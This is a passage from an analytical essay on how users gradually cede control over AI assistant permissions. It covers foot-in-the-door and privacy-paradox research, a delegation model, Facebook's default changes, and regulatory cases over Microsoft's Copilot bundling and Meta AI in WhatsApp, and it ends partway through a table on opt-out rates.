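Psychologists have studied a more active form of gradual acceptance since the 1960s. The foot-in-the-door effect is the rise in agreement to a large request when a smaller one has come first. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, asked women in California to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Agreement was 53% among women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, compared with 22% among those who had received no earlier request. In a second experiment, 76% of people who had put up a tiny road-safety sign agreed to have a large, ugly one on their lawn, compared with 17% of those who had received no earlier request.

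Later experiments found a much smaller effect. Beaman and colleagues pooled the first fifteen years of this research in 1983 and reported that nearly half the studies showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Meta-analyses from that decade put the average correlation between an earlier small request and later agreement at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. For a request that about half of people would grant, that is a rise of about 10 to 20 percentage points. Timing also matters. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) found that people became less willing to agree when the same person returned immediately with the larger request.

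One common explanation is that people who agree to something small come to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees. When a default changes silently, users haven't agreed to anything, so the effect probably has little to do with the bookkeeper's move to Auto mode. It could have more to do with choices she made herself, such as connecting her account and then allowing replies without approval. But the same assistant makes both requests, and she might be put off if the second immediately follows the first.

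Small steps can add up to a large change, but the pension figures give little reason to think that accepting one step makes people more likely to accept the next. If it did, acceptance should rise or at least hold steady from one date to the next. It held roughly steady at Vanguard and fell in the plans that Choi and colleagues studied, even among employees who were still below the cap.

### Acceptance and reversal in a simple model

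Large totals can build up without any momentum. Suppose that each user either approves an assistant's actions herself or has delegated them. Every month a share *a* of those who have not delegated start to do so, and a share *r* of those who have delegated take the task back. If D is the share delegating now, next month's share is

D + a(1 − D) − rD.

The share stops changing when the two flows are equal, so that a(1 − D) = rD. Solving for D gives a long-run share of a/(a + r). If the share starts at zero, it reaches [a/(a + r)] × [1 − (1 − a − r)^t] after *t* months.

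With *a* at 5% and *r* at 1%, the long-run share is 5/6, or 83%. The table keeps acceptance at 5% a month and changes only the reversal rate.

| Monthly reversal rate | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 46% | 84% | 100% |
| 1% | 14% | 44% | 74% | 83% |
| 5% | 14% | 36% | 49% | 50% |

In all three cases, 95% of the users who have not yet delegated decline to do so in any given month, but at least half of all users eventually delegate. The cases look identical after three months, so a company or researcher who followed users for only that long could not tell a population where delegation will level off at half of users from one that will delegate everything.

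The long-run share of people who delegate depends only on the ratio of the acceptance rate to the reversal rate. Halving acceptance to 2.5% or doubling reversal to 2% lowers that share from 83% to 71%. Halving acceptance has the larger effect in the first year, because few people have yet delegated anything they could take back. After a year, 25% delegate if acceptance is halved, compared with 42% if reversal is doubled. A measure that makes reversal easier can therefore seem ineffective for months, even if it eventually reduces delegation as much as one that slows acceptance.

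The model assumes that everyone is alike and the rates never change. The search-engine experiment suggested otherwise, since returns to the old default slowed and about a third of users never thought about the setting. Suppose 34% of users never reverse, the other 66% reverse at 5% a month, and everyone accepts at 5% a month. The long-run share is then 67%, whereas applying the average reversal rate of 3.3% to everyone would predict 60%. A few attentive users who reverse often can raise the average enough to make a population look more watchful than most of its members are.

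The formula describes only how delegation accumulates, and a share of 83% could still be warranted.

### How AI permissions differ from saving rates

The pension evidence comes from steps that are unusually easy to see. OregonSaves' *What is the auto escalation feature* states the whole schedule in advance: one percentage point every January 1, up to 10%, with the option to leave at any time. The steps are all the same size and in the same unit, and each one reduces the next payslip. Even so, the share of people who went along with the increases ranged from under a third to well over half.

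Steps that give an AI system more latitude often lack these features. There is no common unit to show that letting the bookkeeper's assistant send mail was a larger step than letting it draft. Nobody published the sequence of changes in advance or set a cap, and none of the steps left her with less money at the end of the month. Savers at Vanguard often stopped at 6%, a number that meant something to them, but the bookkeeper has no comparable number at which to stop.

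If so many employees refused because they could see the drop in their pay, users should accept AI steps more often than the pension figures suggest, and reverse them less often. A bad enough mistake could have the opposite effect. A mistaken email to a client is more vivid than $40 missing from a payslip, and the user may go to the settings the same day.

Pensions also have a reset that AI accounts lack. About half of new employees (52%) in Vanguard plans with automatic features leave their jobs within three years, and a worker who moves to another firm with auto-escalation starts again at that plan's lowest default contribution rate. An AI assistant's permissions, and the rules a user has added one at a time, usually stay with the account unless the user changes provider or the provider clears them.

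## The gap between privacy concern and privacy behaviour

Long before people granted permissions to AI assistants, they were giving away personal data in small steps, and many told researchers that they minded. If they meant it, privacy is an earlier case of what the erosion claim predicts, in which people accept each step but don't want the combined result. Otherwise, worry about a technology is weak evidence that anyone has lost control over it.

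The privacy paradox is the reported gap between how much people say they value privacy and how readily they disclose data. The name dates from a 2007 article, but researchers had been describing the gap since about 2000.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure the gap is to ask people how concerned they are and compare their answers with what they do. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a 2005 study by Acquisti and Grossklags in which nearly 90% of participants said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. Among those highly concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details.

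In a German experiment, participants could buy a DVD from either of two otherwise identical online shops. One charged a euro less but required a date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Nearly everyone bought from the cheaper shop, although 75% had said they had a very strong interest in data protection. Cofone notes in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that when the prices were equal, participants showed no preference for either shop. This result is harder to reconcile with their stated interest, because choosing the less intrusive shop would have cost them nothing extra.

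Strahilevitz and Kugler studied a situation closer to the bookkeeper's by asking people about Gmail's automated scanning of their email. On average, respondents rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a service without it. Among those who would pay, the median was $15 a year.

### A pizza for three email addresses

The best-known experiment was part of a project, launched in 2014, that gave Bitcoin to undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) compares what these students said about privacy with what they did. The 3,108 students had to choose one of four digital wallets, which are programs for storing and managing the currency. The wallets differed in how well they protected users' data from the government, the wallet company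 and the public. The researchers measured how much each student cared about privacy from each of the three.

The wallets were listed in random order, and that order influenced which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Students who cared more about privacy behaved much like those who cared less. Giving students more detail about each wallet's privacy features made little difference.

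In one study, some students could get a free pizza in return for the email addresses of three friends. An overwhelming majority accepted, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* That figure overstates the pizza's effect if many students would have given the addresses for nothing. Comparing students with and without the offer is a better test, and Athey and colleagues report that small incentives sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. This was apparently true however sensitive to privacy the students had said they were. But the addresses belonged to friends, and people may be more careful with their own data.

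The researchers also offered extra encryption, which would not have made later transactions more secure. About half the students started to add it, but half of those stopped and went back to the easier set-up. According to Athey and colleagues, people readily give up private data for convenience, small incentives, or reassuring but irrelevant information.

The experiment shows that strong opinions about privacy did little to stop a trivial obstacle from changing these students' choices. It does not show that they placed a low value on privacy, since someone who picks a wallet because it is at the top of a list reveals little about how she values its features. Similarly, a user's decision to accept an AI permission setting may depend on where the button is, even if she has firm views about what the setting does.

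### What people ask for their data and what they pay to protect it

The value people place on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh gift cards for completing a survey. Purchases with the $10 card were anonymous, but the researchers could link purchases with the $12 card to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

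| How the shopper got the choice | Share who ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 52% |
| Chose between the two, anonymous card described first | 42% |
| Chose between the two, named card described first | 27% |
| Received the named card, could swap | 10% |

All the shoppers had the same two options and could swap by dropping their card into a bin and taking the other. Even so, those who started with the more private card were about five times as likely to end with it as those who started with the other card. The groups were small, at 71 and 62 people, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of the order in which the cards were described is less certain (p = 0.056).

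*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) reports a survey of 2,416 Americans in which the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. The second figure is 16 times the first, whereas for other goods people often demand about twice what they would pay.

Acquisti and colleagues suggest that this could produce a vicious circle. People value privacy less when they feel they have little of it, so they accept offers for their data more easily and end up with even less. The experiment measured only one round, so the circle is a hypothesis. If it holds for AI settings, a provider that loosens a default also lowers what users would give up to get the old setting back. If few users would then pay for tighter limits, that would be poor evidence that they would have agreed to lose them.

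### General worries and particular choices

Solove argues that the paradox doesn't exist. People who tell a pollster that they value privacy are expressing a general attitude, but when they give a shop their address, they are judging the risk of one disclosure to one recipient. Someone can care a great deal about privacy and still expect the shop to do no more harm than sending a catalogue. The Germans who disclosed their income gave it to a shop that had to follow EU data protection law, so they may have seen little risk.

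He supports this with Tufekci's study of social media profiles. Many participants listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation, which sound more sensitive than a phone number. But men's odds of listing a phone number were three times women's, even after controlling for general privacy concern. Women were probably thinking about unwanted calls, a specific risk that a question about "online privacy" would not measure.

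Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, found that consumers still have strong expectations about what a firm may do with their data after they disclose it. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper who lets an assistant read her mail has not agreed to every use of what it finds there.

Surveys do find a connection between privacy concern and behaviour when they match the question to the behaviour. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) summarises two meta-analyses. Baruh and colleagues (2017) found that concern was unrelated to whether people used social media but was related to how much they shared and which protections they used. Kim and colleagues (2023) found that more concerned people also took more protective measures. In a study that questioned the same people three times, those who became more concerned also shared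 less than before.

Wang and colleagues then surveyed 1,398 American social media users. They distinguished between privacy from other users, which someone might protect by blocking people, and privacy from institutions, which someone might protect by opting out of personalised advertising. More concerned users did more to protect both kinds of privacy.

These surveys and the experiments are compatible because they measure different things. A correlation shows whether worried people protect themselves more than unworried people, but not whether the worried people do enough by their own standards. Suppose worried users turn on three of ten available protections and unworried users turn on one. Concern then predicts behaviour well, even if the worried users want eight. The surveys also rely mostly on self-reports.

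Solove's distinction explains only some of the gap. The Gmail respondents gave their opinion of a practice and put a price on that same practice. For the shoppers in Pittsburgh, the data, the recipient and the $2 were the same, but their choices still depended on which card they had been holding.

### Why worried people still disclose

One explanation is that most people place little value on privacy, whatever they say. The German shoppers who showed no preference at equal prices fit this explanation well. But half of the shoppers who started with an anonymous card turned down $2 to give it up. Acquisti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people paid moderately more to buy from shops with better privacy protection, but only when that information was easy to see.

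The design of the choice matters too. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomised cookie banners, found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the design did not push them to. When an option took extra clicks to reach, many users chose an easier one instead. Others dismissed the banner without choosing, so the default applied. Manipulative design can therefore explain some acceptance, but most acceptances may happen without it.

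Resignation would explain why people who care about privacy don't act to protect it. Solove considers it a rational response, since nobody can keep track of what thousands of organisations do with their data over many years. Athey told the World Economic Forum that consumers may not feel they have meaningful choices, and that they learn to ignore repeated consent requests. If resignation were the main cause, concern should predict behaviour less well among people who think protection is futile. Wang and colleagues expected this, but found that concern was more strongly linked to behaviour among more cynical people. A single survey at one point in time isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the idea that cynical users have stopped trying.

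Present bias means giving too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Someone with this bias plans to guard her data but gives it up when an app offers something now. Economists often diagnose the bias from choice reversals. A person might prefer $100 today to $150 in a year, but prefer $150 in 15 months to $100 in three months, although the wait between payments is a year in both cases.

Cofone points out that uncertainty about risk can produce the same reversal in someone who isn't tempted at all. For example, suppose that whoever owes the money is equally likely to be completely safe or to have an 80% chance of going bankrupt each year. The chance of receiving a payment due in *t* years is then

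½ + ½ × 0.2^t.

The $150 due in a year is worth an average of $90, so the person takes $100 today. With three months added to both dates, the $100 is worth about $83 and the $150 about $85, so she waits for the $150. Her choice changes without her changing her mind about anything, because a debtor that lasts three months is more likely to be the safe kind, which makes the rest of the wait less risky. If the risk were known and constant, adding three months would reduce both values in the same proportion and her choice would stay the same.

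People who disclose information can't know who will buy, leak or misuse it, so they may give more weight to an immediate inconvenience than to an uncertain future harm. Some evidence goes against this account. More detail about the wallets barely changed what the MIT students did, and Solove cites a 2019 experiment in which people with technical backgrounds and a better than average understanding of the risks still wouldn't pay for privacy. But people can't judge how likely a harm is from a list of a product's features.

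### The price of deciding now or later

Cofone designed an experiment to separate temptation from uncertainty. Someone who knows she gives in to temptation should pay to commit herself in advance, much as some people keep no junk food at home. Someone who is uncertain should pay to wait until she knows more.

Participants across the United States answered a short online survey about coffee, and 357 gave valid responses. As a reward, they could choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 voucher if they let the researchers put their name and favourite drink on a website. They could decide immediately, or wait a week for an email with more details about the website and decide then. All vouchers arrived a week after that email, regardless of what people chose or when.

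Cofone assigned participants to three groups. In two of them, the timing of the decision had a price of $1.

| Group | Vouchers if deciding at once | Vouchers if deciding later | Chose private at once | Chose public at once | Chose to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (119 people) | $5 or $7 | $5 or $7 | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118) | $5 or $7 | $4 or $6 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
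| Deciding early cost $1 (120) | $4 or $6 | $5 or $7 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

When deciding early cost $1, the share who put off the decision rose from 22% to 61%. When waiting cost $1, that share fell from 22% to 14%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The share who locked in the private voucher fell from 25% to 10% when doing so cost $1, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and so were mainly responding to uncertainty.

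The rise to 61% is weaker support than it looks. People in that group could get an extra dollar on the same voucher, delivered on the same date, by waiting. Even someone with no interest in privacy had a reason to wait if she was willing to answer one more email for a dollar. The comparison with the smaller fall is also uneven, because a share that starts at 22% has much more room to rise than to fall. Relative to the control group, about half of those who would have decided early switched to waiting when deciding early cost $1, and about a third of those who would have waited switched to deciding early when waiting cost $1. The first proportion is still larger, but the two are much closer than the changes of 39 and 7 percentage points suggest.

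The choices of people who gave up money for their preferred timing are more informative. Seventeen people (14%) gave up a dollar to decide later, and 12 (10%) gave up a dollar to lock in the private voucher. With groups of this size, a difference that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Another 35 people in the same group as the 12 gave up a dollar to take the *public* voucher immediately, which can't have been a way to resist the temptation to disclose. They probably wanted to be finished or missed the better offer, and some of the 12 may have chosen for the same reasons rather than to commit themselves to privacy. The 17 who paid to wait are harder to explain that way, since they accepted extra effort as well as a lower payment. But some of them may just have been putting off a decision, which present bias also predicts.

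The experiment offered little temptation, because even people who decided after the email had to wait another week for the voucher. Cofone acknowledges that people who don't realise they give in to temptation wouldn't pay for commitment. The stakes were also mild by design, since few people have much to fear from a website that lists their favourite coffee. The published materials are also inconsistent. The opening text and the control group's follow-up email mention vouchers of $6 and $9, although that group had been offered a choice between $5 and $7.

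The experiment shows that about one person in seven will give up a dollar to postpone a decision about a small disclosure, but it gives only slight support to uncertainty, rather than temptation, as the explanation. The stronger evidence for uncertainty is that people in some other studies chose more protection when researchers made privacy information easy to see.

The difference matters for AI permissions because the two accounts call for different help. A tempted user would benefit from setting a limit in advance that she can't easily lift, while an uncertain one would benefit from a chance to revisit her decision after seeing what the assistant does. Deciding later is valuable only if she learns something in the meantime and the assistant does nothing irreversible. The bookkeeper had that chance while Claude could only draft replies, since she could read its drafts for weeks before deciding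 whether it should send them.

### Worry about AI and use of AI

Many people who say they worry about AI also use it, but two separate polls can't establish a gap between concern and behaviour, since the worried people and the users may be different people. Research on AI voice assistants has measured both in the same people. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which people with greater privacy concern did not disclose less to the assistant, and another in which concern did not significantly affect whether people intended to adopt one. In a third study, more concerned owners of smart speakers were more likely to switch the speaker off during private conversations or delete its recordings. As with social media, the connection appeared when people were asked about specific precautions.

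*PrivacySIM* (2026) tests whether language models can predict people's privacy behaviour, using a survey of chatbot users by Zufferey and colleagues. The survey measured each person's privacy concern and how often they shared ten kinds of personal data, such as account credentials, wealth and political views. Users who ran a language model on their own computer reported sharing more in most categories, which *PrivacySIM* describes as consistent with a feeling of greater control. These users may differ from others in many ways, but if people disclose more because they feel more in control, frequent disclosure doesn't show that they have stopped caring about privacy.

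*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a clearer conflict between what users say they want and how they behave. Collections of real conversations contain health conditions, email addresses and passport numbers, but they don't record what the users thought about privacy. In more relevant studies, people who described themselves as privacy-conscious still disclosed sensitive information indirectly, through the details of their requests.

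One student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) wanted people to be more careful with chatbots, but also described telling ChatGPT fears that would be hard to share with a close friend. A second student had noticed friends and family doing the same. That student didn't, citing a lack of need rather than privacy. Two interviews can't establish how common either attitude is, but they show that how much someone tells a chatbot doesn't always reflect how worried they are about privacy.

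Some of the gap is only apparent. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reviews research that found that people who use conversational agents tend to be less concerned about privacy than people who don't, and that users share health and lifestyle details but hold back information that would directly identify them. Both findings suggest that concern does affect behaviour, by keeping some people away and making others selective. Holding back identifying information may protect users less once the assistant has access to their inbox, where their name and address are on every message.

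The questions in this research are often too vague to show whether people's behaviour contradicts their concerns. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox* (Merlo, 2025) reviewed 179 studies of privacy with AI, connected devices and related technologies. Few specified the circumstances that make a disclosure acceptable, such as who receives the data and on what conditions. A study of AI permissions would need that detail, because a general question like "Are you worried about AI?" is a poor guide to whether a bookkeeper objects to her AI assistant forwarding a client's tax return without asking.

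Even a well-measured gap between people's privacy concerns and their behaviour would be limited evidence that they are gradually losing control. It would show that people can accept a setting without endorsing it, so their acceptance alone would not justify a loosened default. But it would not show that they had lost anything, because the gap may have been there from the start. It also would not identify the cause, since people may accept a setting because a button is badly placed, because they are resigned, or because they have made a reasonable guess about the risk.

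To detect a loss of control, researchers must ask the same people about the same permission more than once, and the gift-card results suggest that people's concern could fall along with their control. The bookkeeper might object strongly in December 2025 to an assistant that sends mail without asking, but only mildly a year later, when her own assistant already does so. The measured gap would then have narrowed even though she had less control.

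## How providers change defaults in products people already use

The longest good record of how the same people's settings change comes from Facebook. In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network from November 2005 to May 2011. Most were undergraduates at the start. About once a year, the researchers viewed each profile through an account that belonged to the network but had no friends in it, and recorded which of twelve items a stranger at the university could see. The record begins four years before Facebook made two important changes to its defaults, so it shows what users were doing on their own before then.

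### Users hid more until Facebook changed its settings

The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the panel's figures. The twelfth item, the kind of relationship a person was looking for, has no figure for 2011.

| Share of profiles showing the item to strangers | Nov 2005 | Mar 2008 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home town | 79% | 36% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
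| Favourite music | 67% | 39% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Date of birth | 86% | 57% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political views | 60% | 37% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Average of six items that Facebook turned into links in 2010 | 71% | 40% | 15% | 29% | 31% |
| Average of five other items | 53% | 30% | 12% | 10% | 6% |

Between 2005 and October 2009, all twelve profile items became less visible. Profiles were open to the whole university network by default, so people had to act to close them. The researchers could not tell whether someone had hidden an item or deleted it, though surveys from the period suggest that more people were choosing stricter settings.

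The steepest fall came between March 2008 and October 2009, when eleven of the twelve items dropped to between 30% and 41% of their previous share. Many people hiding their whole profile at once would probably cause such an even drop, but it could also reflect a change at Facebook that the researchers did not examine. The decline had begun before then, since every item was already less visible in March 2008 than in 2005.

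In December 2009 Facebook introduced a new privacy interface. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, later alleged that the screens guiding users through it did not adequately disclose that Facebook would override some of their existing choices. For example, a list of friends that a user had shown only to those friends would become public. Facebook settled the case in 2011.

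In April 2010 Facebook began to turn profile entries such as home town, school and favourite music into links to public pages. A dialogue box offered "Link All", "Ask Me Later" and, in smaller type, the option to choose pages one by one, but it had no option to refuse.

By that November, strangers could see the favourite music of 37% of the panel, up from 14% a year earlier (a net increase of about 1,180 people). In May 2011, six of the eleven items with a figure for that month were still more visible than before the changes.

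### Why the reversal points to the provider

The panel's members showed strangers more of the six items that Facebook had turned into links and less of the five that it hadn't. The gap between the two averages changed by 16.5 percentage points in 13 months. If members had simply become more relaxed about strangers, they should have shown more of everything. Stutzman and colleagues count home address among the affected items, although Facebook's announcement mentioned only the current city. Moving home address to the other group barely changes the comparison.

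These users tightened their privacy settings for four years, and the trend reversed only when Facebook intervened. If users had led the erosion, they would have gradually loosened their own settings as they got used to the site. They may have been responding to a growing audience as relatives and colleagues joined, but they were still trying to keep strangers out.

Most evidence on defaults doesn't show what the same people chose before the change. In Facebook's case, the record of earlier choices suggests many users would not have endorsed the result, but some of the new openness may have been deliberate. Facebook said linking to pages had become more than three times as common as filling in the old fields, and a person who links her profile to a band's page may want strangers to see it.

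The panel also can't fully distinguish gradual erosion from a single decision by the provider, because Facebook made two changes within five months and yearly snapshots can't show whether visibility jumped once or twice. Early adopters at one university are not a fair sample of Facebook's later users, though surveys and a study of users in New York found the same earlier trend towards privacy.

### What Facebook itself received

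Facebook could still see the items that users hid from strangers. While panel members were closing their profiles to strangers, users in general seem to have shared more with their friends, and Facebook received all of it. By 2012 a profile had more than three times as many fields as in 2005. Facebook reported in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. Third-party apps also received data. An analysis of more than 9,000 popular apps counted 138 million requests for permission to see a user's birthday, which most of the panel had by then hidden from strangers.

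This evidence is less direct than the panel's, and users may have driven more of the change themselves, because they chose to post more for their friends. Stutzman and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that detailed privacy settings contributed. Choosing exactly who can see a post may make people feel in control and draw their attention to those viewers and away from the company that stores the post. Carnegie Mellon University's *Despite Efforts To Protect Privacy, Users Increase Amount of Personal Information* (2013) quotes Acquisti's summary of the users' position: "While people try to take control of their personal information, the network keeps changing".

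The bookkeeper could make a similar mistake with her assistant by carefully deciding which clients' messages it may read but never considering what its provider keeps.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365

A provider can add an AI function to a product people already use by switching it on for everyone or including it in the price. It can put the off switch deep in the settings or leave it out. It can also make unrelated features depend on the function, reset users' settings in an update, or treat users' earlier consent as covering something new. Facebook had already reset users' settings in 2009, and in 2010 it made users link to a public page to list an interest.

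Microsoft raised the price of its office software by relying on consent that subscribers had already given, and the way to opt out was hard to find. Home users pay for Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs through a subscription called Microsoft 365. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia, and in January 2025 it did the same worldwide. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the company in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan. About 2.7 million people had subscriptions that renewed automatically, so they moved to the new price at their next renewal unless they acted.

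The ACCC gives the example of a customer who bought a Personal plan on 19 April 2024 and switched on automatic renewal. On 9 January 2025, 100 days before the new price would apply, she received an email announcing it and the AI features. A second email on 13 April told her that Microsoft would charge A$159 unless she cancelled at least two days before the 19th, which left her four days. She did nothing, and Microsoft renewed the plan. It treated her agreement a year earlier to the automatic renewal of a product without AI at A$109 as consent to renew one with AI at A$159.

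Microsoft also offered the subscriber a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept her existing features at the old price, without Copilot. Neither email mentioned it. To find it, she would have had to open her account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The regulator alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the plan to keep more people on the more expensive one.

Microsoft denies that it misled anyone but accepts the main facts. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis of Microsoft's defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks, lists these as the price rises, the wording of the messages, and the fact that the two emails and the October blog post did not mention the Classic plan. The company argues that subscribers to software expect it to keep changing, and that delivering the latest innovations is "the essence of a subscription software model".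 It describes Classic as a retention offer for people who were already leaving, and says the plan would get no further AI updates and would eventually end. It also points out that the emails told customers how to manage their subscriptions, and that a support article and a blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.

Maddocks expects these arguments to be hard to sustain, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader. The court had not ruled at the time of that analysis, in July 2026. Microsoft has publicly conceded part of the point. Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion* reports that the company apologised by email and offered refunds ten days after the suit began. In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, it wrote that "we could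 have been clearer" about the version without AI. Subscribers had to switch to Classic to get the refund, and those who ignored the email stayed on the plan with Copilot, so the remedy left the new default in place.

Regulators elsewhere have responded differently to a similar change. New Zealand's Commerce Commission chose not to investigate, according to Gelling (2025), in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened a case in June 2026, partly because Microsoft appeared to have placed customers on the more expensive plan by default. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own case in July. It had made no finding at that point and planned its next update for the end of 2026, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026). A separate CMA inquiry covers the software Microsoft sells to organisations.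 The CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* lists bundling and default settings among the practices the inquiry will consider.

These cases are mainly about money and information, so they are only partial evidence of lost control over an AI system. From January 2025, subscribers could turn Copilot off while staying on the new plan. Those who did so still controlled whether the assistant ran, but they kept paying for it and did not know they could keep the product they already had.

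People may also stay with a default because they don't know about another option, a reason that the experiments on defaults did not identify. The subscriber in the ACCC's example may have been attentive, willing to make an effort and sure of what she wanted, and still have stayed because she believed her only alternative was to give up Word and Excel. A reminder that only repeated the price would not have helped her.

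### Meta AI in WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to its free messaging app WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) said Meta had pre-installed the assistant without any request from users, placed it prominently on the screen and built it into the search bar. According to the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*, WhatsApp called the feature "entirely optional", but users could not remove its blue circle from their list of chats.

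Both descriptions are accurate. Nobody has to tap the circle, and people who never do lose little more than a corner of the screen. But they can't remove the assistant from the messaging app, and putting it in the search bar makes it easier to start using it by accident.

In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that prevents everyone in a chat from activating Meta AI there, according to heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats*. Users have to switch it on separately for each chat. Anyone in the chat can also switch it off, unless a group's administrator has restricted who may change the group's settings, according to *What WhatsApp’s “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does*.

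The same switch stops phones from saving photos and other media automatically, so the bookkeeper can't keep Meta AI out of a chat with a client and still have photographs of receipts saved to her phone automatically. Even if she gives up automatic saving, the client can turn the switch off with a tap, so control over the AI depends on the client's decision as well as her own.

By November 2025 Meta had also added an "Ask" button, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*. On 15 October it introduced new business terms that barred rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp. In December the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms (*Meta AI*, 2025). According to DLA Piper's *Antitrust Bites*, one of its reasons was that consumers' reluctance to change their habits would make it harder for them to switch to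 a competitor later.

In March 2026 Meta readmitted rivals to WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent, at first sight, to the earlier ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access until the case is decided (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Italian authority dropped its case that week because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italy (Armellini, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, 2026).

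The Commission's order protects people who want a different assistant, but not those who want none. The Italian case began over the pre-installed assistant but ended without a ruling on it. Competition law covers whether a company has shut out its rivals, so a regulator can fully succeed under it even if the assistant's button stays where it is.

### The changes side by side

| Change | Before | After | Notice | Way out |
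|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Personal in Australia, from October 2024 | No Copilot, A$109 a year | Copilot, A$159 from the next renewal | Blog post and two emails that did not mention the Classic plan | Classic plan, shown after selecting "Cancel subscription" |
| Microsoft 365 Personal in the UK, from January 2025 | No Copilot | Copilot at no extra charge until renewal, then £84.99 a year | Under investigation | Classic plan at £59.99 |
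| Meta AI in WhatsApp in the EU, from March 2025 | No assistant | Assistant on the main screen and in the search bar | The button itself | None for the button; a separate setting for each chat |
| Rival assistants in WhatsApp, from October 2025 | Free access | Barred, then readmitted for a fee in March 2026 | New terms for businesses | Use a rival outside WhatsApp, until the Commission's order |

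The UK figures come from The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). None of the regulators' announcements gives the number of people who opted out of any of these changes. When Microsoft offered its Australian refunds, iTnews reported that nobody knew how many customers would accept them.

### The case for switching a function on

Providers have a serious argument for these defaults. Many people never open a settings menu, so a useful function that is off by default helps only the few who find it. WhatsApp defended Meta AI by saying "We think giving people these options is a good thing".

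Inattention leaves people with the wrong setting whichever way the default points. Suppose a share *W* of users would rather not have a function, and inattentive users are as likely to want it as anyone else. If it starts switched on, the inattentive people within *W* have something they don't want. If it starts switched off, the inattentive people within 1 − *W* miss something they would have liked. Switching it on does less damage overall when

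*W* × (harm to someone who doesn't want it) < (1 − *W*) × (benefit to someone who does).

If 80% of users would like a function and 20% would not, "off" is the better default only if the harm to each unwilling user is more than four times the benefit to each willing one. The harm from a summary at the top of an email, which a reader can skip, is probably well below that threshold. The harm from a function that sends messages or shares files may exceed it, since a bookkeeper could lose a client over one mistaken message, while each correct one saves her a minute. The providers' argument for turning functions on by default is therefore much stronger for AI that displays something than for AI that acts, and a provider that has done well with the first kind has little reason to expect the same result with the second.

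The search-engine experiment offers providers some further support, since some of the people paid to try Bing then chose to keep it. Microsoft's British subscribers had a similar trial when Copilot was added partway through their subscriptions at no extra charge. But while the researchers asked people to choose at the end of the trial, Microsoft moved subscribers to the more expensive plan unless they opted out, according to The Next Web. Subscribers who liked Copilot were therefore moved to the same plan as those who had never noticed it.

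### Why a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of consent

The opt-out rate depends on how many users want to opt out and how many of those succeed, so a low rate, which a provider may cite in its defense, doesn't by itself show that users accept a default. If *W* is the share of users who want to opt out and *s* is the share of those who succeed, the opt-out rate is *W* × *s*, and the share of users left with something they don't want is *W* × (1 − *s*). The table shows what an opt-out rate of 5% could mean.

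| Share of unwilling users who get out (*s*) | Users who did not want the function (*W*) | Users left with it against their wishes |
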